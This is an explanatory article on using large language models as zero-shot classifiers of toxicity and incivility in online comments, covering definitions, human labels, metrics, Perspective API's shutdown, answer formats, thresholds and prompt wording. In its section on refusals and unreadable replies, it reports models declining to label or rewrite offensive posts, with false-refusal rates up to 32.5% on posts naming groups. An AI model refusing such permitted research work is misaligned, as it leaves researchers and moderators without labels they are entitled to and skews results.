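# Large language models as zero-shot classifiers of toxicity and incivility in online discussions: prompt design and reliability

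## What is being measured when a model is asked whether a comment is toxic or uncivil?

Toxicity classification means identifying online comments that are rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to spoil a discussion. News sites and social platforms use it to hide such comments or send them to a moderator. Political scientists and communication researchers use it to count them, for instance to see whether replies to politicians became more toxic over an election year. For most of the past decade, both groups relied on classifiers, which are programs trained on large collections of comments labelled by people. Many now use a large language model, the kind of general-purpose system behind ChatGPT. They write instructions (the prompt) that describe what counts as toxic, add the comment, and use the model's output as the label. Researchers call this zero-shot classification when the prompt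 contains no labelled examples.

The model's reply is often a single word. What that word measures depends on the definition in the prompt and on the people whose judgements the researcher later checks it against, so it is not a fact about the comment alone.

### Tone and content

A toxic comment, in the usual sense of the word, is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of the discussion. This definition comes from Jigsaw, the Google unit that built the best-known toxicity classifier. In a thread about a new cycle lane, for example, the comment "Nobody here wants your drivel, go and bother another forum" would be toxic.

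Incivility depends only on tone. A comment is uncivil if it is rude, disrespectful or dismissive towards people or their opinions, as in "That's a lazy argument and you obviously didn't open the report." Judging whether this comment is also toxic requires guessing whether it would make readers leave the discussion. It probably wouldn't in a forum where everyone talks like that.

A comment is intolerant if its content attacks or excludes people or groups, even if its tone is polite, as in "With respect, I don't think that party's voters should get to speak at town meetings." Hate speech is narrower. It attacks people for a characteristic such as ethnicity, religion, sex or disability. Most definitions count statements of inferiority as attacks, so "People of that religion are worth less than the rest of us" is hate speech even without a swear word. Most definitions would not cover the town-meeting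 comment, because voting for a party is not usually listed as a protected characteristic.

In *Beyond Hate*, Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026) labelled 2,030 memes from the public Hateful Memes benchmark for both incivility, which concerns tone, and intolerance, which concerns content. Half the memes were neither, 31% were both, 13% were uncivil but tolerant, and 6% were civil but intolerant. A filter for rudeness would therefore have missed about one in six of the intolerant memes, while roughly three in ten of the uncivil ones did not attack any group's standing. The shares will differ in a comment section, since these are memes from a collection designed to be hard for machines.

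Herrmann and colleagues compared their labels with the benchmark's own, which marks each meme as "hateful" or not. The benchmark's label matched their label for intolerance in 89% of cases and their label for incivility in 80%. Even among intolerant memes, over 90% of the racist ones were labeled "hateful", compared with 35% of the politically intolerant ones. A high score on such a benchmark therefore shows that a model can find attacks on identity groups, but it shows rather little about whether the model can detect rudeness, and almost nothing about how it would classify the town-meeting comment. Much of the research on zero-shot prompts uses hate speech data, so this gap matters whenever its results are applied to incivility.

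### Where the human labels come from

No instrument measures rudeness, so researchers ask people to judge it. Typically, several raters read each comment along with a written definition, and the majority's answer becomes the label against which a model is scored.

Herrmann and colleagues had two experts and one trained non-expert rate every meme. The team then held a session to align their readings and reviewed the items on which the experts had disagreed. On incivility, the experts gave the same label to 88% of the memes, while the non-expert matched each of them on about 70%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.77 between the experts and just under 0.4 between the non-expert and either expert. When the experts agree, they outvote the non-expert, so the majority label in this dataset mostly reflects the experts' reading of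 what is rude.

If those figures describe the final ratings, they imply that the non-expert agreed with the majority label on about 76% of the memes, even though that person's own votes counted toward the majority. GPT-5.1, a general-purpose model from late 2025, agreed with the majority on 74% when the team asked it zero-shot, which is about as often as a trained member of the team did. It seems fair to read this either as a good result for the model or as a reason to be cautious about the label.

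A study listed on the website of the team behind Perspective API, Jigsaw's classifier, shows that raters' own identity has a statistically significant effect on how they label comments about identity, so carelessness is not the only reason raters differ. A majority vote hides these differences, because a comment that two out of three raters found toxic gets the same label as one that appalled all three. If the pool of raters leans one way, the labels will lean that way too.

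What is measured also depends on the instructions raters were given. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) compared Jigsaw's published definition of toxicity with the scheme its raters used. The definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to affect readers, but the scheme let raters label a comment toxic if it met either condition. "That's a lazy argument" therefore counts as toxic under the scheme but perhaps not under the definition. A researcher who copies the definition into a prompt and scores the model against Jigsaw's labels is judging the model by a different standard from the one it was given.

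The part of the definition about making people leave is unreliable. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds, and observational work in which toxic Twitter conversations drew more replies than others. The same comment can drive some readers away and keep others in the discussion. A rater asked whether a comment would make people leave must therefore guess how strangers would behave, as must a language model given the same definition in its prompt.

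### Counting the errors

Suppose raters label 1,000 comments and find 80 toxic. The base rate, the share of comments they labelled toxic, is then 8%. A model flags 180 of the same comments, a flag rate of 18%. Of those flags, 60 are right and 120 are wrong.

| | Toxic (human label) | Not toxic (human label) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 60 | 120 | 180 |
| Model does not flag | 20 | 800 | 820 |
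| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged comments that are toxic: 60 out of 180, or 33%. Recall is the share of toxic comments that the model flags: 60 out of 80, or 75%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.33 × 0.75 / (0.33 + 0.75), or 0.46. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower number than an ordinary average is, so a model cannot get a good F1 by flagging everything. The false positive rate is the share of non-toxic comments that the model flags: 120 out of 920, or 13%.

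Accuracy, the share of all comments on which model and raters agree, is 86%. A labeller that never flags anything would score higher, at 92%, because it would agree with the raters on all 920 harmless comments.

Kappa corrects for this by accounting for the agreement that the two flag rates would produce by chance. If raters flagged 8% of comments at random and a model flagged 18% at random, both would flag a comment 0.08 × 0.18 = 1.4% of the time and both would pass it 0.92 × 0.82 = 75.4% of the time, for a chance agreement of about 77%. The model's actual agreement of 86% is about 9 points above that, out of a possible 23, so kappa is 0.39. The labeller that never flags anything has a kappa of 0.

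Most of these numbers depend on the base rate. If the same model, with a recall of 75% and a false positive rate of 13%, were applied to a collection where 44% of the items are toxic, which is the share of uncivil memes in the study by Herrmann and colleagues, precision would rise to 82%, F1 to 0.78 and kappa to 0.63 without any improvement in the model. Researchers often enrich their test sets with toxic comments because labelling thousands of harmless ones wastes money, but precision on such a set does not show what precision would be in an ordinary forum.

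Published scores need the same care. GPT-5.1 did about 18 points better than always choosing the more common label, both for intolerance and for incivility in memes. It was right about intolerance in 81% of memes and about incivility in 74%, while calling every meme tolerant would have scored 63% and calling every meme civil 56%. Herrmann and colleagues also report "weighted" F1, which averages the F1 for both labels in proportion to the number of items with each label. This is a legitimate measure, but a reader who confuses it with F1 for the toxic comments alone will badly misjudge a model. In the worked example above, weighted F1 is 0.88 and F1 for the toxic comments is 0.46.

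### Trained classifiers and prompts

Developers train a toxicity classifier on comments labeled by people, adjusting it until its output fits the labels. The classifier usually outputs a score between 0 and 1, and the user picks a threshold above which a comment counts as toxic. It does not use the written definition of toxicity directly. It reproduces the raters' labeling patterns, including any that the definition does not mention, and a user who means something else by "toxic" cannot give it a different definition.

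With a zero-shot prompt, the user supplies the definition and can quickly change it, for example to count dismissive tone but not swearing. This flexibility is useful, but the prompt is never the whole definition, because the model's interpretation of "dismissive" depends on the text its developer trained it on and on later adjustments that users cannot see. With few-shot prompting, the user also includes a handful of labelled comments to show what should count, without changing the model.

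Training on a large set of labels still helped in the meme study. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open-weight model, scored 56% on incivility zero-shot, no better than calling everything civil. After training on the hatefulness, incivility and intolerance labels together, it reached 82%, ahead of GPT-5.1's zero-shot 74%. These results are for memes and 2025 models, and larger models have come out since. The improvement still makes sense, because the small model learned from the training data how these particular raters applied the labels, which no short definition can fully convey.

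Some newer models, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, combine the two approaches: they are built for moderation and take a written policy as part of their input. Hartmann and colleagues consider this progress, but they caution that whoever writes the prompt now chooses the definition, and that people track versions of their prompts no better than companies tracked versions of their classifiers.

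### The end of Perspective API

This question has become urgent because Perspective API, the standard tool for measuring toxicity, is about to shut down. It launched in 2017, was free and fast, and covered 18 languages. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, some from the comment system of the *New York Times*. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run until 31 December 2026, and users will get no direct help moving to a replacement. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool.

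Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Eighteen critiqued it, 83 used it as a baseline for other classifiers to beat, 50 used it to measure toxicity in studies of online discussion, 29 used it to clean the training data of language models, and 61 used it to grade what language models wrote. The last three groups, 140 papers in all, relied on Perspective for their findings without testing it, so its mistakes went into their results.

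Some papers set out to study hate speech or political incivility but reported Perspective's toxicity score without mentioning that toxicity is a different concept. Gervais and colleagues compared the scores with human labels of incivility in tweets from members of the US Congress, and no threshold brought F1 above 0.33, according to Hartmann and colleagues.

Toxicity scores can rank texts differently from human ratings of incivility. *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (Hede, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) examines February 2019 transcripts of *PBS NewsHour*, Rachel Maddow's show on MSNBC and Sean Hannity's on Fox. Two raters scored each of 219 passages of about 200 words on four scales, such as polite to rude and calm to agitated, and the team averaged the results into one score from 1 (most civil) to 10. Fox scored 7.1, MSNBC 5.0 and PBS 3.9. Perspective also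 rated Fox the least civil, but it rated PBS as slightly less civil than MSNBC (0.17 against 0.15), a statistically significant difference that reversed the human ranking. Counting uncivil speaking turns in the full transcripts gave the same reversal. The team had picked many of the passages because they contained rude moments, so the averages exaggerate how rude the programmes are, but the raters and Perspective judged the same texts.

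A political scientist using Perspective alone would have published the wrong ranking of the programmes, mostly because of two kinds of error. Perspective missed Maddow's sarcastic incivility, giving toxicity scores of 0.10 to 0.15 to passages that people rated above 7. It also associated the vocabulary of subjects PBS reported on with abuse. Hede and colleagues put 2,671 words from the programmes into bland sentences like "Did he say ___?" and found that "gay", "Muslim", "women" and "killed" each pushed at least one sentence over 0.5. Even "you" and "she" raised the score noticeably. Hartmann and colleagues mention later work showing that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, which its documentation did not disclose. If this limit already applied in 2021, it may also have contributed, because Perspective would have scored no more than half of each passage.

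Perspective's scores for the same text also changed over time, because Jigsaw occasionally retrained the model without giving it version numbers. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored a standard set of prompts for testing language models, whose original toxicity scores came from an older version of Perspective. Although the prompts were unchanged, about 10,000 went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number labelled toxic. Rescoring also changed the order of a published ranking of 37 language models. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to repeat this kind of check.

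Outsiders found that Jigsaw's Perspective over-flagged African-American English and rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. It gave an abusive Hindi word a toxicity score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Jigsaw published little about who its raters were or which texts they saw, so outsiders can't tell whether these biases came from the raters, their instructions or the choice of texts.

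The survey is part of a position paper arguing that researchers should build and govern their own replacement for Perspective, and its authors were looking for failures. They acknowledge that Perspective's faults are so well documented partly because Jigsaw was more open than its competitors. Their criticism also does not rule out using several of Perspective's scores with care. In *Profiling digital hate*, Kirchmair, Koban and Matthes treat incivility and intolerance as separate constructs and estimate each from several of Perspective's more specific scores, rather than using one toxicity score for both.

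For new projects, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible. Otherwise, they recommend using models that researchers can download and keep, and publishing the prompt and settings. They are wary of free hosted services such as OpenAI's moderation endpoint, where the model can change while its name stays the same. They have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets to preserve a baseline.

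Platforms are also shifting human review to language models, on a far larger scale. Language models have already taken over more than half of Meta's human review requests and are due to handle 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed in heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta says its new systems' error rate is 13% lower than that of human reviewers, while employees who spoke to the *Guardian* called the change a "mess" (Harrison Dupré, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, 2026).

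The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, opened an inquiry on 1 October into the use of language models in content moderation. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), it asks the public, among other things, how these models compare with the classifiers and human reviewers that came before them.

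## How does a prompt turn into a label?

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To classify a comment, a researcher writes a prompt whose next token answers whether the comment is toxic, then decides how to turn the probabilities into a label.

Suppose the instruction reads "A comment is toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Is the comment below toxic? Answer Yes or No." and the comment reads "That's a lazy argument and you obviously didn't open the report." The model processes both as one text and computes a number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. For example, "Yes" might get 0.30 and "No" 0.49, with the remaining 0.21 going to tokens that would start a different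 reply, such as "This" or "It".

The software then picks a token. At a temperature of 0, a common setting for labelling, it picks the most probable one, so the reply is "No". At a temperature of 1, it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same comment would get a "Yes" in about three runs out of ten. A short piece of code called a parser then searches the reply for an allowed answer and stores it as 1 or 0.

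A researcher who can see the probabilities doesn't need the reply. The usual score is the share of "Yes" among the two allowed answers:

P(toxic) = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)) = 0.30 / 0.79 = 0.38

The last step is to apply a threshold. A threshold of 0.3 would flag this comment, but 0.5 would not. Even a yes-or-no prompt has a threshold, whether or not anyone chose it, because taking the more likely of the two words is equivalent to using a threshold of 0.5.

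### Four answer formats

A yes-or-no answer takes little compute and is easy to parse, but it loses information. Comments that would score 0.38 and 0.01 both get a "No", and the researcher can't make the labeller stricter without rewriting the prompt.

A graded scale keeps some of that information. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) asked several models the same question that crowd raters had answered about news comments, with four options: very toxic, toxic, hard to say and not toxic. The first two count as flags. With more than two options, the reply and the summed probability of the flags can give different labels. If a model gives the four options 0.26, 0.28, 0.06 and 0.40, its most likely reply is "not toxic", although the two toxic options add up to 0.54. Labeling by the reply and labeling by the summed probability are both reasonable, and Yue and Vance used the first for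 Anthropic's Claude models and the second for the open models, which they could run themselves.

When models rate texts on a numerical scale, their ratings can bunch on a few numbers. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, found this when they asked models to rate political texts from 1 to 9, for instance on how negative a campaign advertisement was. Llama-3.3-70B gave most advertisements either a 1 or an 8. A partial remedy is to average the scale points, weighting each by the probability the model gives it. If a model puts 0.6 on 2, 0.3 on 5 and 0.1 on 8, the reply is 2 but the weighted score is 3.5. This usually improved the measurements, though it did little for Llama-3.3-70B, which put nearly all its probability on one number each time.

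Scores tend to bunch even more on a 0–100 scale, despite its finer steps, because models favour multiples of 5 and 10. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, measured the effect of such bunching on yes-or-no tasks unrelated to toxicity. They asked nine models for an answer and a stated confidence between 0 and 1. Because the confidence refers to the answer given, a "No" with confidence 0.95 must be converted to a score of 0.05 for "Yes". Without this step, the most harmless comments would rank among the most toxic. After conversion, the scores ordered the cases well, averaging 0.80 on a measure where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. But each model used only 1 to 13 distinct confidence levels on a given dataset. With so few levels, a researcher who wants to flag 8% of comments may find that one threshold flags 5% and the next one down flags 14%.

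Token probabilities, where available, give a much finer score. Many hosted models don't provide them or return only those of the 20 most likely tokens. When Licht and colleagues tried GPT-4o, typically more than 90% of texts had at least one point of the 1–9 scale missing from that list. *MoVa* (2025), a study of how models classify moral values, gives the chosen label a probability of 1 whenever the opposite label is not in the top 20. This is practical, but it ties all those texts at the end of the scale, so no threshold can separate them.

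The answer symbols also affect the model's output. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) had models choose between A and B. Swapping which letter stood for "true" changed the probability of the same answer so much that the letters were randomised throughout. Randomising evens out the bias toward one letter over a dataset but leaves it in each comment's score. Asking about each comment with both letter assignments and averaging the results would largely cancel the bias, but would take twice as many queries.

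A subtler problem is that dividing by the combined probability of the allowed answers can produce a confident score even when the model gives those answers little probability. Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.04, "No" has 0.01, and most of the rest is on words like "Rude" and "Borderline". The formula returns 0.80, although the two allowed answers together have only 5% of the model's probability. *The Silent Vote* (Badhe, Tiwari and Shah, 2026) tested two small models on comments from Civil Comments, an archive of news-site comments with crowd labels. Where human raters were split, the standard formula still produced probabilities above 0.90.

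Badhe and colleagues' alternative takes the 50 most likely tokens and counts each one toward the labels it resembles in meaning. For Qwen-3-1.7B, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.48 to 0.11. It also raised AUROC, the chance that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random non-toxic one, from 0.78 to 0.88. They did not test large models, which may behave differently.

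The choice between formats depends on what the score is for. A score is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the comments that score 0.8 are toxic. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is not, or the reverse. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2026) compared zero-shot scoring methods and found that the choice of method rarely made a significant difference to accuracy. Confidence stated on a graded scale was the best calibrated but significantly worse at telling the classes apart. That makes it a poor choice for labelling comments, because a researcher with some human labels can correct poor calibration afterwards by rescaling the scores, but rescaling does not change the order of the comments.

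### Generative classification

All four formats ask about the comment. Generative classification instead measures how likely the model would have been to write it. Wang and Chang (2022), in *Toxicity Detection with Generative Prompt-based Inference*, used two prompts, which in their simplest form are "Write a text that contains" toxic content and "Write a text that doesn't contain" it. The model generates nothing. The researcher places the comment x after each prompt and reads off the probability of each of its tokens, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Adding up the logarithms gives one score per prompt:

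s(toxic) = Σ log p(xₜ | toxic prompt, earlier tokens)

s(non-toxic) = Σ log p(xₜ | non-toxic prompt, earlier tokens)

p(toxic | x) = e^s(toxic) / (e^s(toxic) + e^s(non-toxic))

The rule flags the comment if p(x | toxic prompt) > p(x | non-toxic prompt), which is the same as p(toxic | x) > 0.5.

For example, a comment might have four tokens whose log probabilities after the toxic prompt are −3.1, −2.0, −4.2 and −1.7, which add up to −11.0. After the non-toxic prompt they are −3.3, −2.4, −4.9 and −1.9, which add up to −12.5. The label depends only on the difference between the totals, so it doesn't matter that both probabilities are tiny, as they are for any particular sentence. The difference here is 1.5, so the comment is e^1.5, or about 4.5, times as likely after the toxic prompt as after the non-toxic one. This makes p(toxic | x) 0.82, and the rule flags the comment.

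Wang and Chang tested this approach on GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, against question-style prompts scored by the "Yes" and "No" formula above. They used three collections of social media posts: the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), HateXplain, and a set they call Civility, whose labels mark offensiveness rather than incivility. The scores are macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for offensive and non-offensive posts.

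| Method | SBIC | HateXplain | Civility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| List of swear words | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Question-style prompt | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Generative | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Generative, with sample texts | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Wang and Chang conclude that the generative approach is better, but its plain version beat the question only on HateXplain. The version that did better on all three datasets also included a few unlabelled posts from the same dataset, which the question prompt did not. No prompt came close to the word list on Civility, whose compilers had used keywords to find the posts. The model tested, GPT-2, had not been trained to answer questions, and Wang and Chang suggest that it may never have encountered a yes-or-no question about toxicity. Current models are trained extensively to follow instructions, so the main reason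 for avoiding the question has weakened.

The generative rule also assumes that toxic and non-toxic comments are equally common. If only 8% of a forum's comments are toxic, the prior odds are 0.08 to 0.92, and multiplying them by 4.5 gives a probability of 0.28 instead of 0.82, assuming the model's probabilities are accurate. Because the score is a sum over tokens, long comments also tend to get probabilities close to 0 or 1. An average difference of 0.1 per token adds up to 20 over 200 tokens, which puts p(toxic | x) within a few billionths of 1.

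### The threshold is part of the method

Suppose two prompts score the same five comments.

| Comment | Human label | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Toxic | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| 2 | Toxic | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 3 | Not toxic | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| 4 | Not toxic | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 5 | Not toxic | 0.04 | 0.02 |

At a threshold of 0.5, prompt A labels every comment correctly (F1 = 1), while prompt B misses the second comment (F1 = 0.67). At 0.3, the two prompts produce identical labels. They rank the comments in the same order, but a comment must be more toxic to reach 0.5 under B. Comparing the prompts only at 0.5 would wrongly suggest that A's wording detects toxicity better.

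A model can rank comments well and still label them badly if the threshold is in the wrong place. AUROC measures only the ranking, while F1, precision, recall and the flag rate also depend on the threshold. Moving the threshold can correct the labels in that case, but it can't fix a poor ranking. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Husain and Saha, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that scores every failure 0.40 and every success 0.10. These scores separate failures from successes perfectly, but at the default threshold of 0.50 the model flags none of the failures.

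A model that ranks texts accurately can still give scores that are the wrong distance apart. On the campaign advertisements, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B ranked the texts about equally well without examples (rank correlations with human judgement of 0.89 and 0.91), but Llama's typical error was more than twice as large as Qwen's. Llama's scores could be used to pick out the most negative tenth of the advertisements, but not to support a claim that one party's advertisements were twice as negative as another's.

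One way to compare prompts fairly is to have each flag as many comments as the human raters called toxic, starting with the highest-scoring. Yue and Vance report results both this way and at the models' own thresholds, which matters because Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 22% of comments at its own threshold, while the human raters flagged 7.6%. Another way is to tune each prompt's threshold on a labelled sample, for the best F1 or for a minimum precision. Husain and Saha recommend choosing the threshold on one part of the sample and measuring performance on the rest, because a threshold looks better than it is when tested on the comments used to choose it.

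Tuning the threshold on a labelled sample means the method uses human labels, and a paper that calls it zero-shot should report how many. The sample should also have roughly the same share of toxic comments as the forum, because a threshold tuned on a sample that is half toxic will usually flag too many comments on a forum where 8% are. The choice of threshold also depends on how the labels will be used. A platform that hides comments automatically has reason to set it higher than one that sends them to a moderator. The same choices arise in forecasting derailment, where the score describes a discussion that has not yet turned hostile.

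### Refusals and unreadable replies

Sometimes the reply contains no label. The model may refuse to address an offensive comment, discuss it at length without choosing a label, or break the format that the parser expects. Careless parsing then produces a label the model did not give. A program that searches for the letters "no" will find them in "I cannot help with this", and one that searches for "toxic" will find it in "not toxic".

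Detecting refusals also takes care. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a study of bias in model outputs, counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I can't" or had fewer than 50 characters, and the researchers then checked many of the matches by hand. The length rule would discard every one-word toxicity label, and the study did not apply it to numerical ratings for the same reason. The phrase rule can wrongly flag a response that quotes a comment containing "I can't".

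Refusals are unlikely to be spread evenly across posts. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) reports how often nine models declined to rewrite offensive posts in clean language. On two datasets, the rates ranged from about 3% to 20%. On HateXplain, whose posts name ethnic and social groups far more often, the highest rate was 32.5%. Labelling a post is less demanding than rewriting it, so refusals to label are probably rarer, but they may well cluster on the same kind of post. Yue and Vance left out the 198 threads in their sample where Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave at least one reply without an option letter. Human raters had called 9% of the comments in those threads toxic, compared with 7.5% in the threads they kept. The difference is small but in the expected direction.

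Leaving out the comments a model fails to label can make it look considerably better than it is. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 comments, 80 are toxic. A model gives no label for 30 comments, 20 of them toxic, and catches 50 of the 60 toxic comments it does label. Its recall is 83% if the researcher drops the 30 unlabelled comments, but 63% if the researcher counts them as not flagged, which is what happens on a platform where unlabelled comments stay up. Sun and colleagues excluded two models from one of their datasets because the replies were so often malformed. That was sensible for a study of confidence scores, but it would hide a fault in a comparison of labellers.

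Software can also force the model to choose among the allowed answers. This guarantees a reply that the parser can read, but it hides the model's tendency to refuse without removing it. If 95% of the probability was on the opening words of a refusal, the forced label is based only on the other 5%. Recording how much probability the allowed answers had before the restriction would reveal these cases.

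### Models that return only a decision

Since September 2026, several companies have released models that write no reply. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) presented TypeSafe AI's Jev as the first of its kind. Jev takes a text and one or more questions and returns numbers. A question can ask for the probability that a statement is true, a choice among options, or a position on a described scale (Willison, 2026, *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*). These are essentially the formats above with the parsing built in. At Jev's launch price of $0.042 per million input tokens, labelling a million 50-token comments, each with a 200-token policy, would cost about $10. Jev can still make errors, such as giving a harmless comment a score of 0.97, so Almeida's claim that it can't hallucinate is true only in the sense that it generates no text.

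Other developers have built such "decision models" specifically for moderation. According to *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026), Musubi's PolicyLM-1.7B reads a platform's written policy and scores several categories at once, each from 0 to 1, fast enough for live chat. Zentropi's CoPE-B-S1, announced on 22 October in *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026), does much the same. Users can download it, whereas Jev is available only through its developer's service.

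*CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes a 9-billion-parameter model trained to label content under whatever policy it receives, including policies on incivility and toxicity. The training examples contradict one another from policy to policy, so the model has to use the policy rather than a fixed idea of what is harmful. CoPE-B-S1, which was developed from this model, scores 0.766 on Zentropi's own benchmark of how well a model follows a given policy, compared with 0.634 for the company's previous text model.

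Zentropi also reports that when someone asks an ordinary language model several questions in one prompt, its answer to one influences its answers to the others. This affects prompts that cover toxicity, incivility and intolerance together. The company trained CoPE-B-S1 to keep its answers independent, but still suggests asking again, one question at a time, when confidence is low and the decision is sensitive.

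A score without an explanation is hard to question. Willison asked Jev whether each city in the San Francisco Bay Area was a "Good city?", and it ranked Cupertino first and East Palo Alto last without indicating what had counted against East Palo Alto. A user who suspects a similar bias in toxicity scores has to reword comments and see how the scores change. The user also has to choose the threshold. Zentropi acknowledges that no calibration fits every platform, because each one has a different mix of content.

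## Which parts of the instructions change the result, and by how much?

A prompt for labelling comments can name a concept, define it, restrict the answer, list rules and exceptions, and show examples. Changing any of these can change the labels, but the size of the effect varies widely. In early tests, renaming the concept changed accuracy by about 10 points, and telling the model to answer only yes or no reduced the share of comments it flagged by roughly 30% to 70%. With recent models, rules for what does and doesn't count have helped most consistently. Lengthening the prompt with other kinds of detail helps on some tasks and hurts on others.

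### The name of the concept

The first tests date from 2023, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5. *"HOT" ChatGPT* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2023) compared its labels with those of crowd workers on 3,481 comments about political news from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube, in a sample enriched with harmful comments. Five crowd workers judged whether each comment was hateful, offensive or toxic, and the model received the same definitions. "Hateful" meant expressing hatred towards a group or trying to insult its members, "offensive" meant hurtful, derogatory or obscene, and "toxic" followed Jigsaw's definition.

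The published precision and recall imply that GPT-3.5 flagged about 9% of the comments as hateful, 20% as offensive and 42% as toxic when it could answer only yes or no. The raters flagged 12%, 25% and 23%, respectively. The raters labeled slightly fewer comments toxic than offensive, but the model labeled about twice as many toxic as offensive, so they applied different standards despite sharing a definition.

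One comment told a news channel that its story was "completely false #fakenews". GPT-3.5 labeled the comment toxic, but neither hateful nor offensive. The model's explanation was that the dismissive tone was likely to discourage further discussion. This echoes the part of Jigsaw's definition about making people leave a discussion, which the model seems to have applied broadly.

Each concept came with its own definition, so these figures don't show the effect of the name alone. Mu, Wu and colleagues changed only the name in *Navigating Prompt Complexity for Zero-Shot Classification* (2023). They tested GPT-3.5 and OpenAssistant-LLaMA, an open model with 30 billion parameters, on six tasks. One task was to find racist and sexist tweets, which are hate speech rather than incivility. The prompt gave no definition, only a pair of labels such as "toxic" and "not toxic".

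| Label name | GPT-3.5, accuracy | OpenAssistant-LLaMA, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 73.9% | 75.6% |
| Abusive | 72.2% | 64.8% |
| Offensive (the dataset's own label) | 70.4% | 69.8% |
| Derogatory | 68.2% | 58.1% |
| Toxic | 64.1% | 70.7% |

Results depend on how well the category name in the prompt fits the human labels. "Hateful" did best with both models, probably because it describes racist and sexist tweets more closely than "offensive" does. It would presumably do badly on a dataset of rude but unprejudiced comments.

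GPT-3.5 mislabelled between 26% and 36% of the 3,380 test tweets under each name, but only 9% were mislabelled under every one of the five. So roughly two-thirds or more of the tweets it got wrong under any one name were labelled correctly under at least one other. A majority vote across the five names was right 71.4% of the time, which is worse than "hateful" alone but better than the average for a single name. A vote is therefore a reasonable choice for a researcher who has no labelled sample to show which name works best.

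### Adding a definition

Suppose someone writes in a local forum, "This junction is a bloody disgrace, and I nearly got killed there again this morning." A bare prompt such as "Is this comment rude? Answer Yes or No." leaves unclear whether swearing is enough, or whether a comment has to be rude to somebody.

When a prompt doesn't define "rude", the model relies on how people used the word in its training text. Some of them called any swearing rude, and others only insults. The label reflects an undocumented mixture of these meanings, which may be different in the next model.

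The social network Bluesky has a "rude" label, and Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, gave models a description of it, with and without a note on exceptions. Applied to the comment about the junction, their wording has these consequences:

| Prompt | Label the instructions imply |
|---|---|
| "Is this comment rude?" | Unclear |
| Adds that rude content includes "crude language and disrespectful comments, without constructive purpose" | Probably yes, because of the swearing |
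| Adds that crude language is allowed when its target is a situation, object or experience | No, because the target is a junction |

The first addition makes the model more likely to flag a comment, and the second makes it less likely. Even if the model misapplies them, readers of the study can see from them which standard the researcher intended.

Mu and colleagues measured the effect of adding such descriptions to the basic instruction. They took the descriptions from the papers that introduced each dataset. The scores below are macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, and the instruction came before the tweet both with and without the descriptions.

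| Task | GPT-3.5, basic → described | OpenAssistant-LLaMA, basic → described |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 69.1 → 72.1 | 68.2 → 73.3 |
| Complaints | 88.7 → 88.0 | 79.9 → 65.2 |
| Vaccine stance | 73.6 → 73.7 | 63.7 → 73.6 |
| Bragging | 66.2 → 67.4 | 62.6 → 48.2 |
| Rumour stance | 33.3 → 45.7 | 27.9 → 29.0 |
| Sarcasm | 59.7 → 57.9 | 54.8 → 49.9 |

Descriptions helped both models classify hate speech. GPT-3.5 gained most on rumour stance, which meant distinguishing replies that support, deny, question or comment on a rumour. It gained nothing on complaints, a concept everyone understands. Descriptions lowered the smaller model's score by more than 14 points on two tasks. That model was generally sensitive to how instructions were given. Moving the basic instruction from before the tweet to after it lowered its score on complaints by 14.5 points. Current models follow long instructions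 far better, so these losses are mainly of historical interest.

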